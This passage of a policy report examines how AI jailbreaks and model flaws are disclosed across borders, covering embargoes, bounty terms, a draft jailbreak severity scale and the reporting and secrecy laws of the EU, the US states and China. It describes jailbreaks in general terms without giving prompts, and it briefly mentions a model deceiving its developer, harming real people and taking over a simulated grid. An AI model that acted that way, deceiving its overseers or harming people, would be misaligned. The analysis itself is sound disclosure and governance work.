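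Conformity can also benefit a group at the expense of outsiders. The 2013 version of the paper describes mafia bosses whose cartel lasts longer if none of them acts alone. It also discusses Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, and the American public, which had the most to gain, would have had no vote. A vote among the developers and agencies that know of a dangerous flaw would similarly leave out the hospitals and water companies exposed to it.

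### Too many vetoes

The curse works in reverse when any one of several parties can block a useful step. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council has a similar power to block action.

The same arithmetic applies when a disclosure is beneficial but any one party can block it. Suppose a British warning about an American model is worth +1 and needs approval from UK AISI, a minister, the developer and American officials. If each independently makes the mistake of objecting 16% of the time, the chance that someone blocks the warning is 50%. The true figure could be higher, because officials are more likely to be blamed for a harmful publication than for withholding a warning that nobody knew they had.

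Contracts can create such vetoes. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) study outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, and discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings and reveal only that an assessment took place. When the evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such rights make developers more willing to take part, but recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers redact only sensitive information, never a finding just because it is unfavourable. Fear of lawsuits can also prevent disclosure, even without a contract. The workshop report on risk modelling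 warns that, without liability protection, companies have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others.

Vetoes within countries can partly offset the effect of countries deciding independently. If ten countries have the same finding and each requires three independent approvals, the model gives about a 4% chance that a harmful finding comes out and a near certainty that a useful one does. If only one country has the finding, the chance that a useful one comes out drops to 60%. Vetoes are therefore most harmful when only one country can give a warning. UK AISI's report on Mythos 5's actions against real people was such a warning, and one objection in London might have kept it from the public.

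## How are AI flaws reported across borders?

Coordinated disclosure is a practice from software security in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it after an agreed delay. It works less well for AI models, which are harder to repair than ordinary programs.

### How software researchers do it

The researcher first privately gives the program's maintainers enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If she can't reach them, or if many companies use the faulty code, she can ask a coordinator to contact them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has done this work since 1988. Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps it secret until a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. Meanwhile, the maintainers write a fix, and companies that distribute the program prepare their own updates. On the set date, the maintainers release the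 fix with a public warning, and the researcher may publish her account.

CERT/CC normally publishes a reported flaw after 45 days, even if no fix exists. This deadline protects the public because a company cannot keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

### How the PHP embargo failed

In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP broke just before the planned release. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known, and the flaws could let a stranger run code on their servers.

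*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how three groups found the same underlying fault in PHP within six weeks. Two security companies reported it, Calif on August 11 and Wiz on August 24. OpenAI found it independently and sent PHP's maintainers further ways to exploit it on September 18. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's programme for such cases, argues that each new finder makes a leak more likely.

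The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, until a user of the forum Hacker News posted their identification numbers and the affected versions on October 20. The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's team confirmed that fixes were coming and moved the release forward by a day, to 2 p.m. GMT on October 21. Half an hour after that announcement, Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack.

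The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the fix under embargo, shipped it to its customers more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation objected that its team had found no working public exploit. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, judged the reports Lorenc cited unconvincing, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to October 17. Both accounts could be right, since attempts can fail and criminals have no reason to publish a working exploit.

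The forum post gave roughly a headline result, with no method and no exploit. That may have been enough for a skilled reader. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned to his team that a PHP bug was coming, they used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. In 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky coordinated the repair of a flaw in the internet's address system, the details stayed secret for 13 days after the fixes came out, because working backwards from the fixes took unusual skill. Embargoes are harder to keep now that outsiders can search the same code with AI overnight.

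Defenders also got some benefit from the leak. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the EU's emergency response team and Britain's NCSC told organizations to prepare for immediate patching. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

### Why is a model harder to repair?

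One team maintained PHP, and its fix worked for everyone who installed it. In the spring of 2025, CERT/CC handled a messier case involving two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' chatbots. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) names eight affected services, from six American companies, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

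CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, which offered the Grok chatbot, on April 8. It published its notice on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services, but its notice includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which replied after three weeks. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, but also lists the company's chatbot among the services affected by that jailbreak.

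That contradiction reflects a disagreement about what counts as a flaw. If a stranger can run code on a bank's server, the bank and the software maker will both call it a fault. But answering questions is what a model normally does, so when it answers a forbidden one, the developer may regard the result as a lapse in behaviour to reduce over time.

Jailbreaks are also harder to repair completely than software flaws. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a developer usually deals with a jailbreak by training the model or a filter to recognize it, and a variation may still get through. Google gives this as a reason for handling jailbreaks outside its disclosure programme, saying that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods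 let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They may be right about filters on a developer's own servers, but blocking more jailbreaks can also mean refusing more harmless requests, as Anthropic found when it repaired Fable 5.

For an open-weight model, an embargo mainly helps the customers of companies that host it, because those companies can use the time to add filters. Copies already downloaded do not change. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* says that the European technical standard ETSI EN 304 223 calls for developers to have contingency plans for models they cannot easily update. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes, so it has an interest in companies taking the standard seriously.

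### Where can a researcher send a jailbreak?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 96 companies had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Policies that dealt with particular kinds of flaw accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model by studying its answers, 90% of the time and reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time.

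According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

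Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much better terms, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic opened the channel after the US government's directive had taken Fable 5 offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the cyber channel is open and the weapons channel is closed more because of outside pressure than because of the size of the danger. A jailbreak that unlocks weapons instructions may be more dangerous to leak, which would justify some of the difference, but not a permanent ban on telling other developers.

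A researcher who reports a flaw may get no answer from the developer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. One unanswered email proves little about how a company usually handles reports, but developers have a legal reason to avoid such correspondence, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them later.

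Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, has worked with others on a common system for reporting AI flaws. The idea goes back to a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. Longpre and others developed these proposals in a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure. The group had also argued for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Without it, a tester risks trouble because asking a model for forbidden material usually breaks the developer's terms.

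The group then built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms asked for little more about the model than its name, although developers also need to know the version and how the user reached it. The tool requires six fields and produces one report for every affected developer, coordinator and database. It accepts any "flaw", which the group defines to include unsafe behaviour as well as security weaknesses, so reporters need not decide the question on which CERT/CC and DeepSeek disagreed.

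A researcher warning a dozen organizations separately can spend a day or more on forms, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. One of the bodies it connects to is CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and arrange a joint disclosure.

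Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house that would also grade jailbreaks, pay the people who find them, and notify affected developers and "relevant government entities" at the same time. They don't specify which governments. The Chinese government might not cooperate much with an American clearing house that told the US government about every weakness in a Chinese model, and the US government might be just as reluctant if the roles were reversed. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for sharing such information, but the members that Barton-Cooper and Gleave name all belong to American companies.

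### How serious is a jailbreak?

Software companies grade flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. People can disagree about the scores. The PHP leaker claimed a 10 and PHP's own team settled on 9.2, but everyone could tell that the flaws were urgent. Jailbreaks had no such common scale in June 2026, when Amazon's report about Fable 5 led to the American directive. Weeks later, CNAS (2026) still described the severity of that flaw as contested.

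Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, explicitly modelled on the software one, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic describes four measures that an assessor adds up:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools he already has
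- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum, which the assessor can use judgement to raise but not lower.

Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

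This rule also favours Anthropic in its dispute with the government. The company had argued that other models on sale could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. If that is right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero. The rule is reasonable, but a developer should not be the only one to apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar complaint about existing programmes, in which companies grade reports on their own products by criteria that outsiders often cannot see.

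Discoverability scores pose a different problem because publishing a flaw can raise its score without any change in the model. A jailbreak that took experts months to find and is known only to a trusted reporter gets the lowest score, and a public one gets the highest. A low score may therefore partly reflect how well the flaw has been kept secret.

In late November 2026 Anthropic still called the scale an early draft. It covers only hacking, and no equivalent exists for jailbreaks that unlock advice on pathogens. The NCSC and UK AISI had raised a harder problem when they welcomed the first jailbreak bounties. They asked how to judge severity without knowing where a company will use the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A jailbreak that embarrasses a shop when used on its chatbot could do real damage when used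 on an agent that controls a payment system.

### Whom must a company tell first?

China issued its *Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Duan and Xie of the law firm Han Kun write that three authorities share supervision and that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has the largest role. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the ministry within two days, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, shows that the two-day duty is still in force.

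The provisions also restrict publication. According to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, people who publish vulnerabilities must generally wait for a fix and leave out the details, and they need government approval during important events. The provisions bar sharing unpublished details with any foreign organization except the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore report a flaw in an American product to its American maker, but not to CERT/CC.

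Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it, and to report severe security incidents. The manufacturer must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act does not stop outside researchers from publishing.

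In the United States, a company that learns of a flaw in its software usually has no duty to tell the government before it tells its customers. CERT/CC receives federal support, but it relies on companies' cooperation and on its own freedom to publish.

| Rules | First report goes to | Deadline | Limits on researchers | Do they cover a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 provisions | Industry ministry | Two days | Generally no publication before a fix | Unsettled |
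| EU Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, once attackers use the flaw | None | Doubtful in most cases |
| US practice | Whoever the finder or company chooses | None in general | Only what they have signed | Yes, if CERT/CC accepts the case |

The Chinese and European rules plainly cover ordinary faults in the software around a model. If DeepSeek's app let a stranger read other people's chats, that would be a product vulnerability regardless of how the model behaved. A hijacking attack that makes an AI assistant leak its owner's files probably counts too, because it breaks into someone's system.

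Vulnerability-reporting rules are harder to apply to a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text. China's provisions predate ChatGPT and were written for network products, and DeepSeek's answer to CERT/CC suggests how a Chinese company might argue that no vulnerability exists. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts a flaw as actively exploited when an attacker uses it in a system without the owner's permission. That definition doesn't seem to cover a criminal who jailbreaks a model on his own computer, because he owns the system. A website that offers a chatbot may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers products and the remote services they depend on. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

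### One jailbreak, two models

A researcher at a British university finds a jailbreak that makes both a hosted American model and a Chinese open-weight model write software exploits. No general British law requires her to tell anyone, so she chooses whom to tell and in what order.

If a researcher reports a jailbreak to both the Chinese and American developers on a Monday and the Chinese company treats it as a vulnerability, the company must report it to the ministry in Beijing by Wednesday. The American developer may not have opened her email by then. Chinese officials would have a working method against an American product, and she would have no say over who else in the government saw it. Reporting to the American company carries a similar risk, though the sharing is less formal. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the White House the same day Amazon's researchers told Anthropic.

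She would do better to start with the American developer, because it can protect all its users at once by changing its own servers. She should check its reporting terms first, though. If the only channel is a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement, signing could prevent her from ever warning the Chinese company. An open channel like Anthropic's would leave her free to warn it. She could also ask CERT/CC to handle both reports. But in 2025 CERT/CC told DeepSeek and four Western companies on the same day, so if she wants the American developer told first, she should say so before handing over the case.

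Waiting two or three weeks to tell the Chinese developer would leave customers of hosted services exposed longer. The same jailbreak might rate as high on Anthropic's scale for the American model and zero for the Chinese one, because anyone who wants exploits from the Chinese model can already remove its safeguards.

Once the American developer has a fix and the Chinese company has had time to respond, she can publish the main result for both models, including how often the jailbreak worked. She should withhold the exact prompts and exploits, mainly because the same wording may still work on models she hasn't tested, and a small variation might get past the American developer's fix. She can share the prompts privately with other evaluators who want to check her results.

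When a researcher reports a jailbreak, the disclosure timetable binds only the people who agreed to it. A team in Singapore that finds the same jailbreak a week later can publish it the next morning without breaking any promise. The researcher should therefore ask for a deadline measured in weeks and have a short public warning ready from the first day.

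## What happens when disclosure laws and secrecy rules conflict?

The developer of a frontier model often cannot choose whom to tell about the model's flaws. It may have to publish a test result under Californian law, file a fuller version with EU regulators, and keep a US agency's result on the same model secret from both the public and those regulators. A company can comply with most of these duties at once, but in a few cases obeying one rule means breaking another.

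### The European Union

The EU places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must assess and reduce the risk. They must also report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay", according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

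A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a more specific way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report before then, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives 15 days as the longest deadline, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

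The public sees much less, because the Code calls for developers to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office could not enforce them at first. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can now demand documents and access to a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

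*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires officials who handle the files to protect trade secrets, national security interests and information classified under "Union or national law". National law here means the law of EU member states, so an American "Secret" marking has no automatic effect in the EU. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their work. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that these rules favour companies, which can claim trade secrecy with little evidence while regulators must meet a high standard. This criticism applies more to publishing the information than to obtaining it, because Article 78 does not list trade secrecy as a reason to refuse a request.

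The AI Act exempts AI systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a model on general sale is not exempt just because an army also uses it.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states define a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the threshold in Europe but not in the three states. Most duties, and the penalties for breaking the rules, fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

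Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required a large developer releasing a frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot dismiss a dangerous answer by arguing, as Anthropic mainly did about Fable 5, that a competitor's model gives the same one.

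California also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The duty begins when someone is harmed in one of several listed ways, or when a model deceives its developer outside a test and this materially increases catastrophic risk. A capability finding alone does not trigger it, and theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If foreign spies stole a developer's weights, the developer might have to report the theft to the EU within five days but never have to report it to California.

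The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these definitions but cuts the deadline to 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day and also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. From 2028, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and have a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law but does not have to test the model. Lawyers may disagree about when the transparency reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028,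 but the act applies that date only to the frameworks and audits.

All three states let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or American national security, or to comply with another law. The developer doesn't need an official's approval, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Protecting the national security of another country, such as France or Britain, is not a listed ground for redaction, though a developer could often cite public safety instead.

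### China

China regulates public services more than models. Since August 2023, interim measures have required companies that offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The filing includes the company's test questions and its list of blocked keywords, whereas American state laws let developers submit summaries. The public can see which services have completed the process, but not their results.

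The assessment mainly concerns content such as incitement, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. It might never cover a model's ability to attack a power grid. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. But those rules, like China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities, concern faults and attacks.

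China's Data Security Law of 2021 matters more for findings that cross borders, because Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Due at or before release | Incident reports | What the public sees | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force | Model Report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Summaries, where necessary | Trade secrets, security matters, most of the file |
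| California SB 53 | In force | Public summary of risk tests and results | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in danger | The summary and the developer's framework | Redacted passages, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in danger | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | As in California, though the start date is disputed | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in danger | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus the full audit report |
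| Chinese filing and incident rules | In force | Security assessment and test questions to the regulator | 1 to 4 hours for larger network incidents | A list of approved services | The assessment and its results |

### When developers review evaluators' reports

Developers can also limit publication by contract. The Future of Life Institute reported that, in late 2025, outside evaluators of xAI's models could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators, and its own staff rated how harmful the outputs were and wrote the reports. OpenAI had the final say on which parts of an outside report went into its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. Z.ai, which had worked with the state-affiliated institute CAICT, said in its survey response that evaluators could publish without its approval once a model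 was released.

A contract of this kind binds the evaluator but does not release the developer from its legal duties. If a developer's framework relies on an outside test to assess a catastrophic risk, California requires a summary of the result, which the developer writes. The developer could describe an alarming report in mild terms, and an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement could not publicly correct the summary. State law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban helps only if an official learns what the evaluator found.

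California's whistleblower protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not outside evaluators. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool to people who work with model providers, so outside evaluators may find it easier to approach the AI Office than California's authorities.

### One finding under five sets of rules

Suppose it is March 2028, these laws are unchanged, and a Californian company is about to release a hosted model. The company is large and has signed the EU Code. Unlike the leading American developers today, it has a partner that will offer the model in China. In the company's own test, the model takes control of a simulated power grid in seven of ten attempts.

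The company sends the AI Office a Model Report with the score, the method and a description of its safeguards. It publishes the headline result and the score on its website, redacting the attack method on public safety grounds. This satisfies all three states. The Chinese partner files its content tests. Nobody has been harmed, so no incident deadline applies. Each audience gets a different amount of detail, but no rule forbids what another requires.

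Different deadlines for reporting incidents are also easy to reconcile. Suppose an attacker later uses the model to attack a real power grid and the blackout kills 60 people. The company could send every regulator the same short report within two days, or within 24 hours if more people are in danger, and add details later. The states might not require a report if a person directed the attack step by step, because their definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

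Suppose the company had also given the model to the NSA before the release, under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. The agency's testers used a better method, took over the grid in all ten attempts and classified the result. They told the result to two company employees with security clearances.

The company's own score of seven out of ten is still unclassified, because no agency produced it. But the company's agreement with the NSA could still keep the score from being published. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so if the agreement also covered the company's own tests, the company might not have to publish the score in California. A federal agency and a willing developer could therefore use a contract to withhold results from Californians even when those results are not classified.

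New York's and Illinois's laws have no such clause, but the company could redact its public report in those states on national security grounds. Both states also require confidential summaries of risks from a model's internal use, and their redaction clauses cover only published documents. If the NSA's result bore on those risks, the company would have to rely on the constitutional rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law to withhold it. That rule would probably protect a classified score, but might not apply if the company had only promised to keep the score confidential.

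### Where obeying one rule breaks another

The Illinois audit requirement could conflict with federal secrecy law. The developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes, but it cannot show classified passages to an auditor without a clearance. Federal law would prevail, and the developer would probably look for an auditor with cleared staff.

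A dispute with the EU would be harder to resolve, because no court has authority over both governments. If the AI Office used its powers to demand every evaluation of the model, the two cleared employees could not hand over the NSA's result without risking prison. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing. The company would almost certainly obey American secrecy law and contest the fine.

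The AI Office could still get the finding without the American document, since it can demand access to the model and run its own test. If its testers were good enough, they might also succeed in ten of ten attempts, and American law would not stop them from publishing that result. American officials could also send their result themselves, because the EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that guarantee adequate protection. But the US government would have to agree to share the result, and the developer could not decide that for it.

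A Chinese developer such as Z.ai could face a similar problem. If the AI Office asked it for test logs stored in Beijing, the company would risk a European fine by refusing and a Chinese penalty by complying without approval. Chinese officials might not treat the AI Office as a law enforcement body, but the office does enforce a law, so a cautious company would ask them for approval first. They could then delay the European inquiry by not replying.

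Secrecy can also make it hard for a developer to correct an outdated statement. Suppose a company publishes that its model cannot attack power grids, and the NSA then secretly finds that it can. The company made the statement lawfully and in good faith, but repeating it for the next version would be misleading, and suddenly correcting it would hint at the secret. The company could retest the model without using anything it learned from the NSA and publish that result, or it could redact the passage and cite national security.

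Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by asking not to see the government's results, since a company cannot be forced to disclose what it does not know. That would be bad for safety, because the developer is best placed to fix a hosted model and would be doing so without knowing the most serious finding about it.

### Can a confidential file leak?

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York's exemption also covers copies that the state office passes to other government bodies. But a state can exempt documents only from its own law. If California sent a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern public access to the agency's copy. That act has its own exemptions for trade secrets and classified information.

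Anyone living in the EU can request documents from its institutions. The AI Office can refuse if disclosure would harm public security or international relations. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, but then it must consider whether the public has an overriding interest in seeing the document. If the document showed that a widely used model can attack power grids, the applicant could reasonably argue that the public has such an interest, at least in the headline result.

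Article 78 does not limit the power of EU and national authorities to issue warnings. Officials could therefore disclose the main result while keeping the rest of the file confidential.

Courts can also force disclosure. An exemption from a public records law does not usually protect the developer's own copy in a lawsuit, so the families of blackout victims could ask an American judge to order its release. American courts can order disclosure for use in foreign cases too. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a judge could order Intel to hand over documents for a European Commission competition case, although the Commission did not want them. The lower court later refused the request. A judge can limit who reads such documents, but each additional regulator that receives a finding has another copy that someone could request.

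The states' yearly incident reports could also reveal more than intended. Officials have to combine the data and remove names, but so few companies make frontier models that anyone who follows the news might identify the developer from a mention of one incident involving a power grid. California's first such report is due in 2027.

Test results that one jurisdiction keeps confidential are most likely to become public through legal disclosure in another. European officials must keep a Model Report confidential, but California may require the developer to publish a summary of the same tests on the day of release. Europeans could then learn about a dangerous capability from the Californian summary before their own regulator says anything.

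### Could one report satisfy every regulator?

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another's tests, audits or paperwork instead of demanding its own. The American state laws already allow this within one country. State officials can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of every federal report, sent at the same time. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. Congress has not yet passed a rule that would qualify.

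Regulators in other fields already accept checks done in other countries. Since 2019, American and EU regulators have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines, which avoids duplicate visits. A similar arrangement for AI could save developers a lot of paperwork and give small countries access to tests they could not run themselves. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter want the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets.

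One objection to mutual recognition is that countries' rules cover different things. An American report on models above 10²⁶ operations would miss many that the EU regulates, and a Chinese content assessment would not help an official worried about cyberattacks. Developers might also seek approval from the most lenient regulator. Repeated testing is useful too, because in the 2024 pilot it exposed the error in Singapore's maths score, which the American and British institutes might have accepted under mutual recognition.

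Classification makes recognizing test results even harder, because a regulator has little reason to accept a result if it cannot see how the testers got it. Governments could more easily agree on a common incident form, since the three states already ask for the same basic facts: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.
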